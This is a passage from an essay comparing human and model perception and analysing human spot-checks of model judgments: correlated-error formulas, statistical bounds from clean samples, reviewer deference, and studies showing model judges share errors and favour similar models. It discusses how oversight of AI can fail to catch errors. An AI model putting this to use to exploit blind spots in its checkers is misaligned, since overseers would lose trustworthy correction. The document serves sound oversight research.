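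Firestone proposes treating machines in the same way. One method is to give a model human limitations. Researchers can fool image networks with changes too small for people to see, which seems to show a deep difference in how networks and people process pictures. But when experimenters used networks with a simulated human retina, the changes that made them classify a cat as a dog added features that looked doglike to people too. People who saw the altered picture briefly also tended to call it a dog.

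Another method is to give people the same limitations as a model. Networks confidently label certain meaningless patterns as a crossword puzzle or a bagel, but they have to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and his colleague Zhou gave people labels to choose from, people picked the network's answer more often than chance would predict. Sometimes the fairest method is to give people and models different tasks, just as a study of how rats respond to rewards wouldn't use dollars. The minimal fragments are an example of how pictures chosen for one perceiver can mislead researchers about another.

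One difference remained after all of this. Nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million examples. Human limitations couldn't explain the gap, and people and networks chose between the same two answers. The result applies only to the convolutional networks of 2018.

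The idea of competence is harder to apply to a network than to a baby. Firestone argues that networks were always able to classify objects by shape, because they did so after training on restyled pictures. But training changes the network, so the result shows what a network of that design can learn, and the original may have had no such ability. The baby who stares at the floating object, by contrast, hasn't learned about gravity between the two tests.

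Matched conditions can also correct a bias in people's favour. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring animals and machines against an inflated idea of human ability. A similar bias can arise when experimenters exclude participants with low scores or keep only the pictures that people can recognise.

The natural reply is that a person who depends on a checker needs to know how the checker performs in practice. If a reviewer has twenty seconds and a small screen, it doesn't help that they could have found the error in an hour. Firestone asks whether machines process information as people do, and he explicitly separates this from the engineering goal of building them. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* is likewise about how to compare language models fairly with people, and doesn't address whether they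 should be human-like.

The reply therefore seems right for practical purposes. An experiment meant to predict performance at work should reproduce working conditions, even when they are unequal for the model and the person. If a model receives every pixel of a scan and its reviewer sees a reduced copy, giving both the same image would hide a difference that matters.

Knowing whether a person or model has the competence for a task still helps in deciding what to do about a failure. Telling GPT-5 to judge by sight helped it with altered size illusions, but instructions can't help a reviewer see a trace too faint for human eyes.

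### The debate over double dissociations

Teuber described a double dissociation as "what is needed for conclusive proof" that two functions are separate, since a single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder. Dunn and Kirsner objected that a single process can produce even a double dissociation. Davies gives an example from Shallice in which two patients have different amounts of damage to the same system. The equivalent for people and models might look like this, if both score 98% on unaltered pictures.

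| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Light damage to the picture | 95% | 75% |
| Heavy damage to the picture | 40% | 55% |

The person scores higher than the model with light damage but lower with heavy damage. The amount of usable information left could explain every score, without the two having opposite weaknesses. The person copes well until too little remains and then fails abruptly, while the model declines more steadily. Both do worse with heavy damage than with light. The scores could exclude this explanation only if the person did better with one alteration than with the other and the model showed the opposite order.

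Dunn and Kirsner proposed a stricter test, the reversed association, in which the two scores must rise or fall together between one pair of conditions and move in opposite directions between another pair. A single quantity can't produce both results if each score only rises or only falls as that quantity increases.

Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, accept that this rules out a single process but show that the two processes needn't be independent. Suppose a score is the sum of two processes, p₁ + p₂, and the second depends on the first, with p₂ = −p₁². Then

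score = p₁ − p₁²

The score rises until p₁ reaches 0.5 and then falls. The two processes are completely dependent on each other, yet they can produce a reversed association with another task.

We can't assume that a stronger alteration always hurts language models more. In the test that inserted spaces inside words, models did worst at intermediate rates and recovered somewhat at higher ones. If people's performance worsens steadily as spaces are added, then moving from an intermediate rate to a high one will hurt people and help the models. This reversal would show that people and models handle broken text differently, but it wouldn't show that there are two separate cues, because only the strength of a single alteration changed.

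The best-known counterexample to the classical argument is a simulation in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995), which damaged a network that worked out the meanings of written words. Damage to the connections from the spelling layer mostly impaired abstract words, and damage to connections that helped refine the meaning mostly impaired concrete ones. But random damage in either place could produce either impairment. A neuropsychologist who saw these opposite impairments in two patients might have inferred separate systems for abstract and concrete words, which the network didn't have.

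Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, tried to reproduce this in a simpler network with only a spelling layer and a meaning layer. They trained ten versions on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each version and deleted between 10% and 80% of the connections at random. Deleting connections between spelling and meaning usually impaired abstract words more, but at every level of damage some copies did worse on concrete words. Deleting connections within the meaning layer disproportionately impaired only concrete words, so even this network had developed some division of labour.

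They regard a single example of each impairment as enough for a double dissociation. That is a low standard, because among 100 damaged copies a few will probably fall on the unusual side by chance, especially when one average covers only 20 words. But this also helps the critics' case, since a researcher who examines enough patients or damages enough networks will eventually find a contrasting pair. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* presents another network with a single mechanism and argues that its apparent double dissociations are just the two tails of a bell curve.

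Davies thinks the critics are attacking a claim that few neuropsychologists make. In his view, a double dissociation was never a logical proof and only has to shift the balance between competing theories. Chater is more sceptical. He denies that, as a general principle, double dissociations can reliably reveal the structure of the mind, though he accepts that particular cases may be informative in light of other evidence. In practice the two positions are fairly close, since both make the value of a double dissociation depend on which other explanations are plausible.

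### When the aim is to compare cues

A double dissociation between a person and a model can help show whether they respond to the same properties of the input, since we already know they are separate systems. Plaut's network is therefore less of a problem here than in neuropsychology, because the comparison doesn't depend on how either perceiver is divided up internally. If people reliably do better with blur than with inversion, and a model reliably does the reverse, the two must differ in what affects them.

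Some of the objections still apply. A team that tests dozens of models on a dozen alterations and reports the most striking contrast may have found only an extreme chance result, so the contrast should be replicated on new pictures. The reversal may also come from experience with the alterations. A model trained on many inverted pictures and few blurred ones could show it even if it relied on the same cues as people in ordinary photographs. Retraining the model, or giving people practice, would help test this.

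A reliable reversal also doesn't mean that the person uses one cue and the model another. Davies points out that two tasks can both depend on the same two parts of the mind and still dissociate, if each task depends more on a different part. The same is true of cues. Suppose a person gets 80% of the evidence for an object from its outline and 20% from its texture, while a model gets 30% and 70%. Removing the texture takes away most of the model's evidence but little of the person's, and removing the outline does roughly the reverse. The result could be a clear double dissociation, even though the person and the model both use both cues. How often they disagree about ordinary pictures will then depend on how often outline and texture point to different answers.

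## What this means for human spot-checks of model judgments

There are reasonable arguments both for and against having a reviewer who relies on different cues from the model.

The argument for having a reviewer use different cues from the model is that the two will share fewer errors. When Nebioglu and colleagues restored the original background of edited photographs, people still flagged 56% of the edits, while the commercial detector Hive flagged only 10%, though people also raised more false alarms. A reviewer who relied on the redrawn background, as Hive did, would have missed nearly all of the same edits.

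The argument against spot-checks is that the reviewer can't see which cue the model used. The reviewer who watched people's mouths agreed with the model on 95 of 100 videos, but that agreement doesn't predict what the model will do once odd mouths and the software's noise pattern stop occurring together. A reviewer who used the same cue as the model could at least expect that the videos they found difficult were the ones the model was likely to get wrong.

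Both arguments can be right, because people use spot-checks for two purposes. Using different cues from the model helps reviewers catch errors in the items they check, but it makes some of the model's failures on other items harder to predict. Sharing the model's cues doesn't solve that problem, because whatever misleads the model will tend to mislead the reviewer too, and their judgments will still agree.

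### How often both are wrong

In a false agreement, the model and the reviewer make the same error, so nobody flags it. For two judges who answer yes or no, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the square roots are the standard deviations of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between the errors. If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and only the first term remains. For two equally accurate judges, ρ equals error consistency. The formula gives the share of items that both judges get wrong, but when a question has more than two possible answers, they may give different wrong answers.

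Gorbett and colleagues also define coverage, the share of the more accurate judge's errors that the other judge exposes by disagreeing:

coverage = 1 − false agreement / min(p₁, p₂)

The table shows both quantities for a reviewer who errs on 10% of items and a model that errs on 5%.

| Correlation between errors | False agreement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the highest possible) | 5% | 0% |

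False agreement, where the reviewer and the model make the same error, can vary tenfold even if neither one's error rate changes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, a reviewer who is right 90% of the time catches only about half of the model's errors. At 0.69, the reviewer makes every error the model makes, and so catches none.

The reviewer exposes a larger share of the model's errors if they are the more accurate of the two. With the error rates swapped, they expose 95% at a correlation of 0, 75% at 0.3 and still 50% at the maximum, because they can't miss more of the model's errors than the number of errors they make themselves.

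A reviewer whose mistakes are less correlated with the model's can catch more of the model's errors than a more accurate reviewer. The next table compares two invented reviewers on 1,000 items, 50 of which the model gets wrong.

| Reviewer's error rate | Correlation with the model | Model errors exposed | Objections to correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.3 | 25 | 75 |
| 30% | 0 | 35 | 285 |

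The reviewer with the 30% error rate exposes ten more errors but raises 210 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful a missed error is and how easily someone can settle a disagreement.

### Items that are hard for everyone

People and models may make related errors even if they judge by different cues. In a similar case, software engineers once hoped to make critical systems safer by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among the finished versions. This works best if the versions fail independently, which the engineers assumed they would.

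Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why independent work needn't lead to independent failures. They defined the difficulty of an input as the share of all programmers whose program would fail on it. For two programs by randomly chosen programmers,

P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The two judges' failures are independent only if every item is equally hard. For example, suppose each judge has a 5% chance of erring on any of 90% of the items and a 55% chance on any of the other 10%. Each judge errs on 10% of items. If their errors were independent, both would err on 1% of items, but here both err on 3.25%, a correlation of 0.25. This correlation can arise even if the judges neither copied each other nor used the same cue.

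Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification, to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers ran every program on a million test cases, and even the least reliable one failed on less than 1% of them. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with the roughly 126 expected if they had failed independently.

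Some of the programmers had made the same mistake in different ways. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, for instance, more than one tested for an angle of zero but forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Because of this mistake, one program failed on 231 tests and another on 37, and the first failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, but they also consider other explanations, including that testing removes unusual mistakes more easily than common ones.

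A person and a model can misjudge the same video even when they use different cues. The person may watch the speaker's mouth while the model relies on a noise pattern, but a dark, blurry video may hide both. That may be why both the recruited crowd and the detector misjudged one extremely blurry video in the deepfake study.

A person and a model may also find different items hard. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, adapts the formula to this case. If b is the chance that a model makes an error on a given item and t is the chance that the checker misses it, then

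P(error escapes) = average b × average t + covariance of b and t

The covariance is positive if the items that mislead the model also tend to mislead the checker, and negative if the checker does best where the model does worst. Ghanem expects people and models to share fewer errors than two similar models would, but says this has to be measured for each pair. Deliberately choosing different methods can help, as *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed for programs.

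A second opinion still helps when its errors are correlated with the first, though it helps less. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. But a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

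### What a clean spot-check shows

Suppose a reviewer checks a random sample of n items and never objects. If the model errs on a share e of items and the reviewer notices a share s of its errors, each reviewed item has a chance es of exposing one. The chance of no objections is therefore

P(no objections) = (1 − es)ⁿ

This falls to 5% when es is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 95% confidence, then,

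e ≤ 3 / (ns)

If the reviewer notices every error, this becomes 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The table applies the formula to a sample of 300 items, drawn from 100,000 model judgments, in which the reviewer found no errors.

| Share of errors noticed | Upper bound on the error rate | Errors there could be in 100,000 judgments |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1% | 1,000 |
| 30% | 3.3% | 3,300 |

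The reviewer who notices 30% of errors would have to check 1,000 items without objecting to establish the same 1% bound.

Other fields have long used this reasoning. In medicine, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three for trials that found no harm, but also advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. Vets include thoroughness in the calculation. When they work out how many herds must test negative to show that a country is free of a cattle disease, they allow for infections the test misses. *Lumpy skin disease epidemiological report IV* assumes a test that detects 80% of infections and aims to rule out infection in 3.5% or more of herds. Its answer is 106 herds, close to the 107 given by the formula above, 3 / (0.035 × 0.8).

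Organisations that rely on spot-checks may not know s for their reviewers, whereas vets can measure how often a blood test misses an infection. *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* estimated how well 30 reviewers recognised adverse events in medical cases. The best caught 93% of them and the worst 6%, with an average of 65%. If reviewers of a model's judgments varied as much, a clean sample of 300 would put the model's error rate below 1.1% with the best reviewer and below 18% with the worst.

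An average s can also mislead, because a reviewer may notice most errors of one kind and almost none of another. Suppose a reviewer notices 90% of errors that leave a visible flaw and 10% of those that don't. If a test contains equal numbers of both, s is 50%, and a clean sample of 300 gives a bound of 2%. But if nearly all of the model's real errors leave no visible flaw, the correct bound is about 10%.

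If reviewers can't see a certain kind of error at all, s is zero, and no number of clean samples can put an upper limit on how common it is. Adding more reviewers who can't see the error doesn't help either, whereas two people who each independently notice 30% of errors will together notice 51%. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, likewise write that catching errors depends on both how detectable they are and the overseer's ability. They warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so.

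### When the cues separate after the check

The bound applies only to items like those in the sample. Suppose half of all videos are fake, and a model catches every fake that contains the noise pattern but misses every fake that doesn't. At first, only 1% of fakes lack the pattern, so the model is wrong about 0.5% of videos. A reviewer who notices 70% of the model's errors checks 300 videos and finds none, which has about a 35% chance of happening. The bound on the model's error rate is then 1.4%, above the true rate of 0.5%.

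Then forgers switch software, and 60% of fakes lack the pattern. The model is now wrong about 30% of videos. The bound was correct for the old videos but doesn't apply to the new ones.

If the reviewer keeps checking, however, they will soon find the problem. Each new video has a 21% chance of exposing an error (0.3 × 0.7), so the chance of finding none in the next 20 is below 1%. A reviewer who depended on the noise pattern would find no errors, no matter how many videos they watched.

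When people and a model judge by different cues, the model's failures are therefore harder to predict but much easier to notice once they begin. This favours frequent small checks over a single large one wherever the material may change. Perturbations can add to ordinary spot-checks by letting an experimenter remove the noise pattern and see what the model does without it, instead of waiting for forgers to remove it.

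### When models check other models

Developers often use one language model to check another. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) studied how far the errors of such models overlap. They had nine models mark written answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. They also gave the models multiple-choice versions of the same questions and measured how similar their mistakes were. Their measure extends error consistency to account for which wrong answer a model prefers and how strongly.

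Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own, even after the researchers accounted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama-3.1-70B got 51% right on the multiple-choice versions and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when from different developers. If that trend has continued, models have become less useful as checks on one another while people have come to depend on them more. But the models they compared are now about two years old, and the trend is a correlation measured on multiple-choice tests.

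Gorbett and colleagues asked 15 models to judge the same true and false claims. On average, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. The researchers then used a simple classifier, called a probe, to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. This reduced false agreement to 9.1%, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the models' ordinary answers. Disagreement between two probes revealed only about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors.

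Pairing models from different families, such as Llama and Qwen, lowered the correlation between errors but did not consistently reduce false agreement. With one type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.26 and false agreement fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula helps explain why the gain was so small. For two judges who each err on 20% of items, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces false agreement from 9.8% to 8.2%. Lowering both error rates to 15% instead, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces false agreement to 6.8%. A checker from another model family helps little if it is also less accurate.

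The formulas also apply to human checkers, but the measured correlations don't, because neither study included people. Models' errors may coincide partly because models learn from much of the same text by similar methods. People learn differently, and in the experiments with distorted photographs they shared more errors with one another than with most models. That is some reason to expect a lower correlation between a person and a model than between two models, at least on photographs. False agreement may still be no rarer, because a person may be less accurate than a second model.

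### When the reviewer sees the verdict first

The models in both studies also answered the questions separately, whereas a human reviewer usually sees the model's verdict. Some participants in the deepfake study gave up correct answers after seeing the detector's wrong ones. If a reviewer who would notice 70% of errors accepts the model's verdict on half of the items without checking, s falls to 35%, and the bound from a clean sample of 300 rises from 1.4% to 2.9%.

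Ghanem recommends that reviewers record a judgment before they see the model's. The participants in the deepfake study did this and still deferred to the model afterwards, so whoever runs the check should compare the model's judgment with the reviewer's first answer, not the revised one.

A reviewer who never objects to the model's judgments may have stopped judging independently. Reviewers make mistakes, so they should sometimes object when the model is right. If a reviewer wrongly objected to just 1% of correct judgments, the chance of no objections in 300 items would be about 5%, even if the model were perfect. Ghanem makes a similar point about people who never override a model that is known to make errors.

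### How to audit a spot-check

An audit can estimate which of a model's errors human reviewers would notice. No study described here carried out all of the steps below, but several tested individual ones. The example throughout is an insurer that uses a detector to find edited photographs in damage claims and has staff check a sample.

1. **List the cues that the model and the reviewers might use.** For the insurer, these might include the redrawn background, the file format and badly drawn objects. Past errors and knowledge of how the developers trained the model are good places to start. Heatmaps and reviewers' own explanations can suggest cues, but they are not proof, since several popular heatmap methods failed when researchers tested them. An audit can easily miss a cue that nobody thought of.

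2. **Remove or alter one cue at a time in items whose correct answer is known.** The insurer could edit its own photographs and then restore the original backgrounds. It should also make a control version that looks equally strange but keeps the cue. Researchers have tested this step thoroughly, and recombining the parts of edited photographs showed very clearly what the detector Corvi2023 relied on.

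3. **Give the same items to the model and to the people who normally check it.** The reviewers should have their usual screens and time limits, and should answer before they see the model's verdict. The insurer can then test whether the drops differ, and calculate how often both are wrong on the same items. Makino and colleagues tested radiologists and networks on the same mammograms in this way, though to compare how they perceive lesions, not to audit a working check.

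4. **Estimate s separately for each type of error.** The best material is errors that the model has really made, mixed into the reviewers' ordinary work. People who know that half of the items are fake may look harder than they normally would, so the errors should be rare and unannounced. If the insurer has too few real errors, it can plant artificial ones, but reviewers may find these easier to notice. Ghanem proposes checking for this by dividing the share of the model's own errors that reviewers miss by the share of planted errors that they miss. If they miss 60% of the model's errors and 40% of the planted ones, the ratio is 1.5, and planted errors alone would make the reviewers look better than they are.

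The estimate needs a fair number of errors of each type. If reviewers notice 15 of 50, the estimate of s is 30%, but the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 44%. Using 19% instead of 30% raises the bound for a clean sample of 300 from 3.3% to about 5%. Medical and veterinary researchers routinely estimate how many cases a test or reviewer misses. Ghanem describes an equivalent for people who check models and offers hypotheses about what it would show, but doesn't test those hypotheses.

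5. **Send the items that people can't judge to another kind of check.** If the insurer's staff miss most small edits with the original background restored, it could ask customers for the original camera files or send someone to inspect the damage. A hospital could compare error rates between groups of patients. A second model is also an option, but the insurer should first put it through the same tests, since the deepfake detectors that Postiglione and colleagues added to a crowd of people helped on a standard benchmark but not on home videos.

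Staff will still have to choose which of the remaining items to review. Vets often test more animals from the groups most likely to be infected. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) call this risk-based sampling in their review of ways to show that livestock are free of a disease. The insurer could similarly review more of the photographs in which the cues seem to conflict, as long as it also keeps a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. Gorbett and colleagues tested a related idea on pairs of models. Among claims that both models accepted, they selected the tenth on which at least one model's probe was least certain. About 23% of those claims were false, compared with 10% of accepted claims overall.

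The insurer should repeat the audit whenever it updates the detector or the photographs change noticeably, because either can affect which errors the detector makes and how many the staff notice.
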